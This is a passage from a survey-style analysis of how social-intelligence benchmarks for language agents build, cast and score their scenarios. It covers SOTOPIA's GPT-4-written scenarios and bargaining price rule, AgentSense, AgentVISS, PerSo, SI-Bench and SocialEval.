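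The simulated person has no pay to lose, so the test measures only whether they seem willing to donate. In the original data, more than a third of the people who agreed to donate gave nothing. A static test can avoid this problem by using the real donation as the correct answer. In *Detecting Winning Arguments with Large Language Models and Persuasion Strategies* (2026), models read the persuader's messages and predict how much the other worker gave, but they don't have to persuade anyone.

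Other persuasion tests involve the same choice between real outcomes and free conversation. *Ψ-Bench* (2026) also uses simulated people, and gives them individual personalities on the grounds that people differ in what persuades them.

### Structures and rule-based scoring

A short program can score the outcome of all five games, given the private information and the players' final entries.

| Dataset | Conversations | The players' interests | What a rule can check | Pay |
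|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal or No Deal | 5,808 | Partly opposed: several goods, valued differently | Points; whether the deal is Pareto optimal | $0.15, plus $0.05 for a maximal score |
| CraigslistBargain | 6,682 | Opposed over one price | Final price against both targets | Not reported |
| CaSiNo | 1,030 | Partly or wholly opposed, depending on priorities | Points | $2, plus 8.33 cents per point |
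| MutualFriends | 11,157 | Shared | Whether both chose the right friend | $0.35 per success |
| Persuasion for Good | 1,017 | One player wants something from the other | Amount donated | Task payment, less any donation |

The same behaviour can help in one game and hurt in another. A television buyer who reveals their target price gives the seller an advantage, because the seller loses every dollar the buyer saves. A camper who admits to not caring about firewood may get more water in return. In MutualFriends, hiding information only wastes time. A model's average score over scenarios from all these sources could therefore stay the same while the model became tougher in price negotiations and less helpful in shared searches.

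In persuasion, only the persuader begins with a goal, which is to get the other person to give something up. To make a scenario with two private goals, a writer would have to invent one for the person being persuaded, such as saving for a school trip. The conversation might then turn into a negotiation over how much to give.

Rule-based scoring also requires players to end each game by formally submitting a price, a split, a choice of friend or a donation. SOTOPIA has no such step, so its agents can say "let's do $225" and leave, and a judge model has to work out from the text whether they made a deal.

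### What paid play leaves out

Random pairing on a work platform removes the relationship that many social situations depend on. The players are strangers with no reason to expect to meet again, so a player who bullies a neighbour out of the firewood doesn't have to deal with them afterwards. Chawla and colleagues note that a poor relationship can damage later rounds when the same people negotiate repeatedly. CaSiNo's question about how much players like their opponent captures some of this, but the answer has no effect on the opponent. The players also have little reputation to protect with each other, so they risk little by lying about their circumstances or about which items they want.

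Most of the players also don't receive the goods they bargain over, such as a car or firewood. Pay can replace some of the motivation that real goods would provide, but the pay schemes differ widely. In Deal or No Deal, a player who raised their score from 4 to 6 earned nothing extra, because only a maximal score earned a bonus. In CaSiNo, the same two-point gain was worth about 17 cents, and a player who got every package would have earned a $3 bonus, more than the base pay. The donations in Persuasion for Good were real, but limited to the payment for one task.

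A real buyer can usually try another seller, so how hard it makes sense to push for a lower price depends on what others charge for a similar item. In CraigslistBargain, a buyer who quits ends the game without a deal. CaSiNo gives each player 5 points for walking away, but that is far below the 18 points each would get from an even split when their priorities are the same. Players in these games therefore have a strong reason to accept almost any offer, and agreement rates may be higher than they would be in an open market.

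People still refuse bad treatment, even in paid games. He et al. trained some CraigslistBargain bots to get the best price from a simulated partner, which had itself learned from the human conversations. The bots learned to repeat their offer and never give way, because the simulated partner often agreed after a few turns. Human partners became annoyed, and one of these bots reached a deal in only 22% of its games with people, compared with 91% when two people played each other. The models are old, but the result shows a risk of building a simulated partner from recorded conversations. This one reproduced people's habit of agreeing without their willingness to refuse.

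The players' location may also matter. Lewis et al. and Chawla et al. recruited only workers in the United States, so the conversations can't show how people haggle in places where bargaining over everyday purchases is more common.

Despite these limits, conversations between paid participants have features that model-written ones may lack. *How Do LLMs Persuade?* (2025) compares Persuasion for Good with DailyPersuasion, a set of conversations generated by GPT models. The generated conversations typically last 10 turns and go straight to the request, while the human ones average 20 turns, open with small talk, approach the subject gradually and end with a goodbye.

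## Turning a dataset item into a scenario for two agents

SOTOPIA leaves out the human conversations recorded in its source datasets. For example, it keeps the advertisement and the buyer's target price from a second-hand sale, but nothing the two workers said to each other. GPT-4 then wrote the text of the scenario. Zhou and colleagues describe two ways of doing this, which differ in how much GPT-4 had to make up.

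For 60 of SOTOPIA's 90 scenarios, GPT-4 generated a situation with two private goals, using a source item as inspiration. The items came from Social Chemistry 101 (20), Social IQa (20), Deal or No Deal (10) and NormBank (10). The other 30 scenarios came from CraigslistBargain and MutualFriends. For these, the authors copied data from an item into a fixed template, and GPT-4 mainly polished the wording. The paper doesn't give the split between these two datasets, so it's unclear how many of the scenarios are sales.

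### Scenarios inspired by a vignette

The prompt for the 60 inspired scenarios was a single sentence followed by a vignette, a short description of a social situation. GPT-4 had to write scenarios and goals based on the vignette and some examples, and to look for "one point that both sides may not agree upon initially" and would need to resolve together. Zhou and colleagues print the prompt without the examples. The examples may have mattered a lot, because language models tend to imitate those in their prompts.

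Suppose the vignette is about someone who runs a blender at 5am, which is rude according to a rule in Social Chemistry. It mentions only that person and implies that someone else is trying to sleep. GPT-4 might make the sleeper a flatmate, and write that one flatmate wants a smoothie before an early train while the other wants quiet until seven. The blender and the hour would come from the corpus, but GPT-4 would have invented the flatmate, the train and both goals. It could instead have written about two strangers in neighbouring hotel rooms, or a couple whose baby has just fallen asleep. These would be quite different tests, since a stranger can complain to the front desk and a partner has to keep living with the other person afterwards.

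Many norm and commonsense items lack conflict, and the prompt adds it in the same way every time. A request for one point of disagreement will tend to produce disputes about a single issue, whereas a flatmate who complains about the blender may also be angry about unpaid rent. The prompt also assumes that the two people need to settle the matter together, but someone who wants to end a friendship or turn down a persistent request has a social goal that doesn't depend on the other person's agreement. The blanket scenario fits the pattern well because the only issue is whether to share one blanket. It is unclear how closely the other scenarios fit, because GPT-4 was only instructed to "try".

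Deal or No Deal is an awkward source for this kind of prompt. If GPT-4 picks one object for the characters to argue over, they can't make a trade that benefits both, like the swap of the ball for the hat. If it keeps all the objects and their original point values, such trades are still possible, but GPT-4 has to get the values right and give the characters a reason to care about them.

One everyday scenario on the Sotopia website has two friends meeting in a coffee shop, one of whom is having trouble paying the bills. It could have started from a confession about debt, a question about someone who asks for a loan, or a norm about who pays in a café, so a reader couldn't identify the source item from the scenario alone or predict the scenario from the item alone. Money trouble isn't a disagreement by itself, so the private goals have to create one, for instance by having one friend hope for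 a loan that the other would rather not give.

The 60 items produced 60 scenarios, apparently one each, so the effect of the source item can't be separated from the effect of GPT-4's choices. If GPT-4 had written ten scenarios from the blender item and ten from each of several others, a researcher could compare the variation within items with the variation between them. More variation within items would mean that GPT-4's choices mattered more than the source.

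### Templates for sales and searches

A template leaves much less room for invention. Hugging Face's *Dataset Card for CraigslistBargains* shows a sample entry from the sales data for a car charger, with a title, the seller's description, a listed price of $10, a buyer's target of $7 and a seller's target of $10. To make a scenario, the authors would insert the title and price into a sentence about one person selling an item and another trying to buy it. They would then give GPT-4 this sentence and the description, and ask it to make the sentence "fluent and natural".

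A second template produces the two private goals. Each includes the character's role and target price, a penalty for a significantly worse price and a bonus for a better one. Here Zhou and colleagues also told GPT-4 not to change the meaning. The wording does not specify the size of the penalty or bonus, or how far from the target a price must be for the difference to be significant.

In one of the finished sale scenarios, a dresser and matching nightstand from the furniture chain Crate & Barrel cost $200. They are in decent condition, except that a handle has come off the dresser and might be possible to reattach. The buyer's target is $152, and the seller's is $172.50. The template is still easy to recognise in the final text. The loose handle gives the buyer a reason to ask for less and the seller something to play down.

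About 81% of the advertisements in CraigslistBargain had photos, but SOTOPIA's agents get only the text, so the buyer has to judge the dresser's condition from the description.

Zhou and colleagues found that templates gave them much better control than inspiration and left little to edit by hand, although each dataset needed its own prompts. Once the prompts exist, generating more scenarios takes almost no extra work. The advertisements and buyers' target prices in CraigslistBargain would be enough for 4,206 sale scenarios. But all of them would involve two people negotiating one price, so a benchmark could grow to fifty times SOTOPIA's size this way without adding a new kind of social problem.

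MutualFriends went through a similar process, though the paper doesn't include a template for it. Copying is particularly useful here because if GPT-4 rewrote the lists of friends freely and changed one employer or left out one name, the players might have no friend in common, making the task impossible. Deal or No Deal similarly depends on exact numbers, so a template would arguably have suited it better than using its items as inspiration.

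### The price rule

In the original sales game, no price could meet both players' targets. SOTOPIA takes the buyer's target from the dataset but calculates a new one for the seller:

seller's target = L / (1 + m)

L is the listed price and m is a random markup. The rule treats the listed price as the seller's real target plus a margin. For the $10 charger, the buyer's target is $7. With a markup of 0.25, the seller's target is $8, so no price meets both targets. With a markup of 1, the seller's target is $5, so the bargaining zone, the range of prices that meet both targets, runs from $5 to $7.

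Zhou and colleagues drew m from an exponential distribution with a rate of 0.5. In such a distribution, small values are the most common, and the probability that m is at least x is exp(−0.5x). If the buyer's target is a fraction b of the listed price, a bargaining zone exists when L/(1 + m) is no more than bL, which means that m must be at least 1/b − 1. The probability of a zone is therefore:

P(zone) = exp(−0.5(1/b − 1))

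CraigslistBargain sets the buyer's target at 50%, 70% or 90% of the listed price. The probability that some price meets both the buyer's and the seller's targets is about 0.61, 0.81 and 0.95 respectively, or 0.79 overall if the three buyer's targets are equally common.

By the same calculation, many of these sellers would be very easy to please. A seller's target is below half the listed price in 61% of draws, and half of all sellers of a $200 dresser would have a target under $84. When He and colleagues trained bots to play the original game, they set the seller's bottom line, the worst price on the bots' price scale, at 70% of the listed price. Under SOTOPIA's stated rule, 81% of sellers have a *target* below that. A buyer facing one of them can probably get a good price without much skill.

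These figures depend on 0.5 really being the rate. An exponential distribution can also be described by its scale, which is 1 divided by the rate, and the two are easy to confuse in code. NumPy, a widely used Python library, takes the scale. If the authors' program used 0.5 as the scale, the average markup would be 50% instead of 200%, and bargaining zones would be much rarer:

| Buyer's target, as a share of the listed price | Smallest markup that gives a zone | Chance of a zone if 0.5 is the rate | Chance of a zone if 0.5 is the scale |
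|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 61% | 14% |
| 70% | 43% | 81% | 42% |
| 90% | 11% | 95% | 80% |

The dresser's price fits a scale of 0.5 somewhat better than a rate of 0.5. The listed price is 16% above the seller's target, and a markup of 16% or less would come up in about 27% of draws with that scale, compared with about 8% with that rate. One sale is weak evidence, but the markups in all the sales would probably show which was used, and Sotopia has published the episodes from the original experiments.

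The dresser also raises a doubt about the buyers' targets. The buyer's target of $152 is 76% of the listed price, which isn't one of the three fractions used in CraigslistBargain. The listed price or the target may have changed when the item was adapted for SOTOPIA, in a step the paper doesn't describe. If buyers' targets were 76% of the listed price, the chance of a zone would be 85% with the stated rate and 53% with the scale.

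The example Zhou and colleagues use to explain private goals has no bargaining zone. A seller has listed an antique chair at $100 and wants $90, while the buyer wants to pay $80. At least one of them has to miss their target, and both miss if they settle at $85. The dresser has the same problem, with a gap of $20.50. In one dresser episode, the seller came down in steps to $157.50, but the buyer stayed at $152 and left.

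What a sale tests depends on whether a zone exists. If there is one, both characters can succeed, and the hard part is getting a good price without revealing how much they would accept. If there isn't, they have to decide who gives up how much, or recognise that they should walk away. Neither can see the other's target, so they don't know which situation they are in. About 4 of 20 sales would have no zone with the stated rate, and about 11 would have none with the scale. This difference affects what a high goal score means, because a model can do fairly well in a sale with a wide zone by accepting any price that meets its target. Comparisons between models are still fair, since all the models play the same sales.

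### Checks by the authors

The authors checked all the scenarios by hand and changed them where necessary. Their guideline required the situation and goals to be plausible, natural and gender-neutral, and any constraint on the characters to be consistent with both. It also said that the description of the situation should not mention names or occupations, and that goals should not suggest too specific a strategy. In the guideline's example, a goal can mention offering "financial benefits", but shouldn't tell the character to buy the other person a bubble tea.

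Under these rules, if GPT-4 had made the early riser in the blender scenario a nurse, the checker would have to remove that occupation. A goal that suggested buying the flatmate earplugs would need vaguer wording. "Flatmate" isn't one of SOTOPIA's five relationship types, so the checker would have to replace it with one that is, such as friend or acquaintance.

These rules allow many different pairs to be cast in the same scenario and leave the agent to find its own approach, but they also remove details that can matter. The loss is probably greatest for NormBank, because many of its norms depend on a person's role. The guideline allowed scenarios to require certain occupations, but checkers had to discard any scenario for which they could not find more than five suitable pairs. A dispute between a barista and a café manager might therefore have to be rewritten without those roles or discarded.

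Zhou and colleagues removed 10% of the scenarios. The counts for the six sources add up to the final 90, so they must have started with about 100 drafts or replaced the ones they removed. They don't report which sources the rejected drafts came from, but more were probably written from inspiration than from templates, because templates needed little editing.

The guideline doesn't include a comparison with the source item, so a scenario could differ greatly from its source and still pass. Passing is therefore no evidence that a scenario preserves anything from a human-written dataset. This isn't a fault in a test of social skill, because a good scenario doesn't have to resemble its source.

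Nobody outside the team appears to have rated the realism of the scenarios. The team recruited 43 crowd workers, but they scored finished episodes. Their believability ratings measured whether an agent acted naturally and in character, which is possible even in an unlikely situation. The team members who checked the scenarios had chosen the prompts and knew what each scenario was for, so they may have been more forgiving than a stranger would be. Their check was still stricter than the process behind SOTOPIA-π, a later method for training models on similar conversations, which used generated scenarios without this kind of filtering.

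### Casting the characters

GPT-4 also wrote the 40 characters. It filled in each character's name, age, gender, pronouns and occupation as free text, while personality traits, moral values, personal values and decision-making styles came from fixed lists. GPT-4 then gave each character a secret and a piece of information that other people know about them.

The authors then corrected a small share of the profiles that seemed unrealistic or inconsistent. Their example is a nonbinary character with the pronouns he/him. Some nonbinary people use those pronouns, so the correction made the character more typical but not more realistic. Plausibility checks can easily have this effect because they catch unusual cases as well as impossible ones.

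SOTOPIA's final cast has 20 men, 18 women and 2 nonbinary people, aged 21 to 63. Some source items have to change to fit this age range. In the Social IQa item about Robin changing Aubrey into clean clothes, Aubrey might well be a toddler. If a scenario kept the change of clothes, Aubrey would have to be an adult, and the scene would probably be about illness or disability.

SOTOPIA combined its character profiles with the scenarios afterwards, so the two have little connection. In the dresser episode, the buyer is Micah Stevens, a 25-year-old pharmacist who secretly loves to dress up his dog. The seller is Jaxon Prentice, a 40-year-old investigative journalist who once fabricated evidence against a corrupt politician. Jaxon values power and achievement, which might affect how hard he bargains, but his profile doesn't explain why he is selling the dresser or what he needs $172.50 for. A real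 seller who is moving house on Friday has a reason to take a low offer, while Jaxon has only a target price. Combining profiles and scenarios afterwards does let SOTOPIA use five different pairs of characters for each scenario, so it can test whether an agent adapts to the person it is talking to.

To create relationships, the authors sampled random pairs of characters, had GPT-4 invent a relationship and a background story for each, and corrected the results. They sampled the pairs of strangers separately. The final pool covered all five relationship types:

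| Relationship | Pairs | What each character sees of the other's profile |
|---|---|---|
| Family | 31 | Everything except the secret |
| Friends | 30 | Everything except the secret |
| Romantic partners | 30 | Everything except the secret |
| Acquaintances | 29 | Name, occupation, pronouns and public information |
| Strangers | 30 | Nothing |

Zhou and colleagues write that they sampled 90 pairs in addition to the strangers, but the four other types add up to 120. They may have added either the friends or the romantic partners later, since leaving out either type gives exactly 90. The nearly equal counts suggest that they balanced the types on purpose, since GPT-4 would be unlikely to produce such counts by choosing freely. The pool of pairs therefore can't be used to estimate how often people deal with relatives or strangers in daily life.

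The 30 romantic pairs also require some of the 40 characters to have at least two partners, since 40 people can form at most 20 exclusive couples. This causes no problem within an episode, because each conversation stands alone. But the cast is a set of separate pairings, not a small community in which, for example, a mutual friend could hear about a broken promise.

A more important limitation is that SOTOPIA didn't use the background stories in its experiments. Two friends in SOTOPIA know each other's age, job and personality, but have no shared past. They differ from strangers mainly in how much of each other's profiles they can read. In the blanket scenario, Mia can't remind William that she lent him her sleeping bag last summer unless she makes it up. People who know each other well often rely on this kind of history to ask for favours or refuse them.

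The small cast also explains why narrow occupational requirements were a problem. With 150 pairs, the average character belongs to 7.5 of them, or 1.5 per relationship type. If Micah were the only pharmacist, a scenario that needed a pharmacist talking to a friend would usually have only one or two possible pairs. More characters could have been added, as the paper suggests for future work, but each would also need relationships that fit with the existing ones, and this was found to require human checking.

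Reusing the same characters adds to the statistical dependence between tasks. The 450 tasks have 900 roles, filled by 40 characters, so each character appears in 22.5 tasks on average. A model that handles one character badly, perhaps by revealing an especially tempting secret, will score lower in many tasks. A fair estimate of uncertainty would have to account for both the 90 situations and the 40 characters.

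### What survives the rewriting

A scenario most reliably keeps the topic of its source item. GPT-4 may use even that only as a starting point for invention, but random topics are still useful. Without them, a language model tends to reuse a few plots, and an item about a blender or a cigar can push it towards something it wouldn't otherwise have written. Researchers could test how much this helps by having GPT-4 write another 60 scenarios from the same prompt without any vignettes and comparing the variety of the two sets. Zhou and colleagues don't report such a comparison.

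Some scenarios keep the original payoffs. A sale keeps its item and roughly its price, but the seller's new target changes the bargaining problem and makes the original human results less useful as a standard. The workers who sold the television in CraigslistBargain were aiming for the full listed price, so we can't infer from the $225 they settled on what a good negotiator would get from a seller with a target of, say, $150. Search tasks probably stay closest to their source, if the lists of friends were copied correctly.

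Most of the conflict in the 60 inspired scenarios comes from GPT-4, even where the dataset item hints at a conflict, as the Reddit title about the ex's Spotify access does. GPT-4 also helped word all 90 scenarios, including the sales, and created every character. Calling SOTOPIA's situations human-written because they came from human-written datasets would therefore be misleading.

This limits what a comparison between sources can show. In the Sotopia software, each scenario's record has a field for its source, so a model's score can be calculated separately for each dataset. A gap in scores between sales and everyday disputes would be fairly easy to interpret, because the two have different structures. A gap between Social IQa and Social Chemistry would be harder to interpret, because GPT-4 wrote both sets of scenarios from the same prompt, and with only 20 scenarios in each, a few unusually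 hard ones could produce the whole difference.

Using GPT-4 to write the scenarios and characters may also have affected the original ranking of the models. GPT-4 judged the episodes and was one of the four agents tested, and it ranked first. This may reflect its greater ability, since the other three models were weaker on most tests at the time. But if GPT-4 tends to write disputes that end in a polite compromise, an agent that tends to offer polite compromises has an advantage. Testing the same four agents on scenarios written by another model or by people would show whether the ranking depends on who wrote the test.

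## Scenarios from scripts, recorded conversations and hand-written cases

Several benchmarks start from film scripts, recorded arguments or cases by hired writers instead of an older dataset. Many of SOTOPIA's source items lacked a conflict, so GPT-4 had to invent one. A film scene usually already has a conflict between people who want different things. A recorded argument also has an outcome, and a hired writer can include whatever a test needs.

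### AgentSense

Mou, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentSense*, made 1,225 scenarios from film and television scripts. All nine titles are drama, including *Harry Potter*, *The Silence of the Lambs* and *American Psycho*, though the researchers call them "real-world scripts". Screenwriters have to hold an audience, so their characters probably keep secrets and get caught more often than most people do. The researchers acknowledge that some scenarios may be dramatised. Two sitcoms, *Friends* and *Derry Girls*, supplied 53% of the 1,300 scenes, so most of the material is at least about friends and families.

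GPT-4o split each script into scenes, and the researchers dropped those with little dialogue. For each remaining scene, GPT-4o wrote a background that would make sense without the rest of the story and listed what each character wanted. It rewrote goals that depended on another character's goal or that specified what the character should do. It also rewrote or deleted goals that a conversation couldn't settle, such as fixing a television or maintaining one's dignity.

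Some scenarios also include private facts. In an example from *Friends*, Chandler finds a photo of Monica in a gym while they are at a party. Monica wants to hide that she has taken a gym course, and Chandler wants to find out her secret. After the conversation, the agent playing Chandler has to choose whether the secret is that Monica adopted a monkey, found a part-time job, took a gym course or went to see her colleagues. Chandler hardly needs to talk to her, because he already has the photo.

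To stop models from recognising the plot, the researchers had GPT-4o replace telltale places, such as Facebook's headquarters, and replaced the characters with empty slots. This left 245 templates. They filled each one with five different casts from a pool of 859 profiles, compared with SOTOPIA's 40, following rules about age, gender and occupation that would, for example, keep a fifty-year-old from playing a middle-school pupil. But, as with SOTOPIA's 450 tasks, the number of situations, here 245, is the better measure of variety.

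Six graduate students checked the templates, with three judging each one. They assessed whether the goals were achievable and clear enough to score, and whether the private facts were sufficient to answer the questions and not known to everyone. Agreement beyond chance (kappa) was 0.79 in one group of students and 0.61 in the other, and 37 templates needed further review. A template could meet these criteria even if hardly anyone would ever be in the situation it described.

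Agents then played the scenarios for up to 15 turns, and three judge models voted on whether each character had achieved each goal. GPT-4o achieved 88.4% of its goals, Qwen2.5-14b, a much smaller open model from Alibaba, achieved 88.1%, and Llama-2-13b achieved 30.9%. These models are now old, but the near tie at the top suggests that the scenarios were already too easy to separate the better models.

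Mou and colleagues also tested whether changing the cast affected the scores, and found no significant difference for 92.6% of templates. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the test compared the spread of scores among a template's five casts with the spread across all scenarios. So a template could pass even if changing the cast mattered as much as changing the whole situation. The templates that failed included emotional scenes that depended on details of the original characters' lives.

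### How much the scenario text gives away

A model that recognises a scene from *Friends* may remember how it ends. To test whether models recognise the sources, Mou and colleagues gave 11 models the background of one scenario per template and asked them to name the source. The models were right in only 3% to 7% of cases. Removing names and places therefore seems to have hidden the sources well, although a model might still reproduce a familiar plot without being able to name it.

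In a second test, the models answered 100 of the private-information questions, three times each, before any conversation had taken place. The result was more worrying, because GPT-4o got 62% right, while guessing among the four options would give 25%.

| Model | Correct before any conversation (100 sampled questions) | Correct after conversation (full set) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62% | 76.9% |
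| Qwen2.5-72b | 60% | 76.1% |
| Llama-3-8b | 54% | 69.7% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 51% | 68.4% |
| Llama-2-7b | 35% | 33.1% |

The two columns come from different sets of questions, so the difference between them isn't the exact benefit of talking. The 62% figure is based on only 100 questions, which gives it a margin of error of about ten points either way. If the two sets are equally hard, GPT-4o scored 37 points above chance before any conversation and 52 points above it afterwards, so about 70% of its advantage over guessing came from the scenario text and the answer options. Llama-2-7b seems to have learned nothing from its conversations.

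GPT-4o had been told to make the wrong answers so plausible that nobody could pick the right one from the scenario alone, but the test shows that it often failed. A better measure of what each agent learned from its partner would be to ask it the same questions before and after its own conversation and count only the answers that changed from wrong to right.

### AgentVISS

Chandler and Monica appear again in AgentVISS, a benchmark that adds pictures. *Can Agents Read the Room?* (Wan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) introduces it with an example in which Chandler says he is fine, but his face and posture show that he isn't. Monica notices and responds supportively, which an agent given only his words would have no reason to do.

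AgentVISS has 240 scenarios, all from the first season of *Friends*. The researchers used subtitles to match each piece of script to the video, picked a frame that showed the characters together, and had an image model turn it into a stylised group picture and separate portraits. GPT-5.4 then wrote the scenario descriptions and the tasks. During a conversation, an agent can change its character's expression, and an image editor updates the portrait.

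Each character also has a way of handling information, such as honesty, exaggeration or deception, and a way of handling conflict, such as competing or avoiding. The set has 80 scenarios at each of three levels of conflict, set by how many of the characters are competitive. This balance is useful for comparing models, but because of it the set can't be used to estimate how often people argue, even in *Friends*.

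Each of the 585 roles has four tasks. Two test whether the agent stays in role, one by handling information as instructed and the other by handling conflict as instructed. The other two are adjusting to what the other characters say and show, and achieving a particular social outcome. Judge models scored seven agents on all four tasks, giving a quarter of the credit for partial success.

| Task | Agent describes the pictures in words first | Agent uses the pictures directly |
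|---|---|---|
| Handling information as instructed | 93.9 | 94.0 |
| Handling conflict as instructed | 95.1 | 94.4 |
| Adjusting to others | 49.6 | 31.2 |
| Achieving the outcome | 75.2 | 73.6 |

These are averages over the seven models, out of 100. Agents were much better at adjusting to others if they first had to describe the pictures in words. The effect was largest for Claude Sonnet 4.6, which scored 71.8 with descriptions and 34.1 without. Wan and colleagues conclude that a model with access to an image won't necessarily use what it shows when deciding what to do.

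The high scores for staying in role are less informative because the judges could read the agents' private thoughts as well as their words. An agent told to avoid conflict might get credit partly for thinking that it should. GPT-5.4 also wrote the tasks and judged the results as well as taking the test. There is no obvious sign that this helped it, since it came last of the seven at staying in role and fifth on the other two tasks.

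### Recorded conversations

*PERSO* (Zamani, Esfahanian and colleagues, 2026) uses 200 recorded discussions from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a "delta" to replies that change their minds. From each discussion, *PERSO* takes one reply that earned a delta and one that didn't, both of which the poster had answered.

In PerSo, models read arguments but don't take part in them. In one task, a model reads the original post and two replies, rates how persuasive each reply is, and is correct if it gives the higher rating to the one that earned the delta. In the other, it reads the post and one reply, then answers multiple-choice questions about what the poster will believe, feel and intend in their next message. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote those questions using the poster's actual next message, which the tested models don't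 see.

Three computer science students took the test without seeing the answers, then checked the questions for 40 of the 400 exchanges with the poster's answer in view. In the check, they agreed closely on beliefs (an average kappa of 0.91) but less on intentions (0.71) and emotions (0.62).

The best model at picking the persuasive reply, Qwen-3.5-397B, was right 76% of the time. The best of the three students scored 75%, but on only 20 pairs, so the comparison is weak evidence on whether models match people. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was best at predicting the poster's state of mind, scoring 83% for beliefs, 80.5% for intentions and 59% for emotions.

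Reply length may explain part of the first result. Winning replies were on average 56% longer than losing ones, and a rule of always picking the longer reply would score 65.5%. Zamani and colleagues therefore removed 33 pairs in which the winner was about five or more times as long as the loser, and Qwen's accuracy fell to 71.3%. The rule's score would fall more, to about 59%, because it would have been right about all 33 pairs. Qwen must therefore be using something besides length, and its lead over the rule is slightly larger on the remaining pairs.

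The choice of discussions also makes the task less personal. The winning reply had to have more upvotes than the losing one, which excludes cases where an unpopular argument persuaded the poster. Understanding the particular person may matter most in those cases. Upvotes may also partly result from the delta, if other readers upvote a reply because they can see that it succeeded.

*SI-Bench* uses private chats from a Chinese social networking application. Each dialogue ends with a difficult message, such as a rejection, a sarcastic remark or a test of the other person's commitment, and the model has to write the next reply. Pairs of annotators selected these messages and kept only those on which they completely agreed. As with Social IQa, this probably removed some of the most ambiguous cases, which is a drawback for a test that includes ambiguity as a category.

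Eight models and a graduate student in psychology replied to 312 of the messages. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored well above the student at explaining the other person's motives (8.0 out of 10 against 5.7), but slightly below at replying (5.9 against 6.4). This is another case of models explaining people's behaviour better than they respond to it. The scoring guide may also have affected the result. It gives full marks to replies that take control of the dialogue and only half marks to adequate but more defensive ones, so someone who prefers to let a sarcastic remark pass would score badly.

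### Hand-written and template-based cases

For their static test, Qi and colleagues had two psychology researchers write 137 items instead of taking them directly from recorded material, because real conversations call on many skills at once. The researchers worked from a list of 34 narrow skills, which was based on theories of social intelligence, interviews with ten experts and further rounds of expert judgment. Twelve other people rated the items for clarity, fit with the intended skill and bias, and the writers revised any item that scored below 3.5 out of 5. This check was stricter than the one SOTOPIA's scenarios received, but it applied to single questions, which are much easier to control than conversations.

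Hired screenwriters wrote the 153 branching scripts in *SocialEval*. Its list of situations comes from interdependence theory, which classifies behaviour by how people weigh their own interests against those of others. A character can pursue, balance or sacrifice their own interests, and can favour, balance or neglect other people's, which gives nine combinations. The researchers dropped chitchat because it has no clear goal, and withdrawal because they considered it rare. The remaining seven are cooperation, negotiation, assistance, altruism, competition, induction (getting someone to act against their own interests) and conflict.

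In one script, three bullies corner a boy called Ming Qin in a school toilet and demand money. If he begs and hands it over, he gets away for the moment. If he stands up to them and says he is calling a teacher, they beat him and take the money anyway. The tested model picks Ming Qin's lines from the options provided, and each choice leads to another scene until the story ends in success or failure. The scripts average 9.5 plot lines but only 1.4 successful endings.

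Up to three inspectors reviewed each script for plausibility, coherence and correct labels, with an average agreement rate of 95%. GPT-4o translated the Chinese originals into English, and professional translators checked the results. Models did worse than people overall, and tended to choose kind and positive behaviour even when it made them miss their goal. But whether kindness fails depends on the endings the screenwriters wrote, and in a bullying scene, for example, a different writer might have had the bullies run away when a teacher was mentioned.

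Authors can also write templates and let a simulation determine what happens. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Objectively Benchmarking Social Intelligence for Language Agents at Action Level*, wrote 30 templates for a simulated town in which other language agents live, work and talk. One agent gets a task, such as holding an art exhibition in the park, which the others don't know about at first. The task is a full success if five of them turn up at the right time.

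| Kind of task | Templates | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Public event at a fixed time and place | 10 | Number of people who attend |
| Appointment with a particular person | 5 | Both do the planned activity at the same time and place |
| Finding companions for an outing | 5 | Number of people who come along |
| Online event | 5 | Number of people who take part |
| Asking for help | 5 | Share of the steps that others carry out |

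Wang and colleagues score actions because an agent may agree to something and then not do it. People do this too, as the broken promises to donate in Persuasion for Good show. Counting who came to the exhibition avoids guessing from the conversation who will come. However, the score doesn't measure how the guests felt about being asked, so an agent that pestered the whole town into coming would get full marks. The guests are also language models, which may give in to pestering more easily than people do.

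Running a whole town is expensive, so the benchmark also has a cheaper version with 325 conversations. Each starts from a point in a simulation that the researchers saved, along with both characters' memories. A language model then checks whether the agent conveyed or agreed on the necessary details, such as the time and place. This version again measures only what the agents say.

Writing scenarios by hand is also useful for filling a known gap. SOTOPIA's characters have no shared past, so *LIFELONG SOTOPIA* (2025) has the same characters meet repeatedly. It also includes harder, hand-written scenarios that depend on earlier meetings. In one, a character at a trivia night wants an answer from a friend on the opposing team, who wants to keep it secret. In an earlier scenario, the friend was the one asking. A good player can remember what worked last time or point out that a favour is owed.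 People maintained their goal scores on these scenarios, but language agents didn't.

### Comparison with rewriting a dataset

| Route | Source of variety | Main cost | Privacy risk | Known outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting a dataset | Source items and a model's additions | Prompts and checking | Usually low | Rarely usable after rewriting |
| Film and television scripts | Plots of a few titles | Model use and checking | Very low | The scriptwriter's ending |
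| Recorded conversations | Whatever people discuss on one site | Filtering and labelling | High | Sometimes, for what people really said |
| Hand-written cases | A theory and the writers' imagination | Writers' time | Low | Decided by the writer |
| Templates in a simulation | Different characters and histories | Running the simulation | Low | Recorded from the agents' actions |

Writing cases by hand takes a lot of skilled labour. *SocialEval* needed screenwriters, inspectors and professional translators for its 153 cases. *SocialArena* (2026) has 5,702 scenarios, about 37 times as many, synthesised by systematically combining features of social situations, such as formal or informal settings. Automatic filters and manual review removed the weaker ones. But a list of features can't add the kind of detail that a screenwriter might remember from school.

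Documenting a scenario's origin can conflict with hiding that origin from models. AgentSense's sources are easy to list, but its process deliberately removes the clues that would let a reader match a scenario with its scene. SOTOPIA's inspired scenarios are also hard to trace, because GPT-4 invented most of their content. PerSo uses the original posts and replies as its test material, so no rewriting step could have changed them.

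Privacy is harder to protect when scenarios come from real conversations. ChangeMyView is public, but its users wrote to win arguments, not to test models, and someone could search for a distinctive sentence and find the account that posted it. Changing the wording would prevent this, but it might also change what made a reply persuasive. *SI-Bench* removed identifying details from its chats and shortened long ones, while trying to keep the slang and dialect that make them realistic. Film characters don't raise this problem, and datasets such as Social IQa have already replaced most personal details with invented ones.

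Known outcomes are the best reason to use recorded conversations, but they are hard to combine with interaction. A delta shows that one particular reply changed one person's mind, but not what would have happened if a model had replied instead. Making PerSo interactive would require someone to play the poster, and the real outcome would no longer apply. *SocialEval* keeps its outcomes by limiting the model to prepared options. The simulated town lets agents say anything but relies on other models to react as people would.

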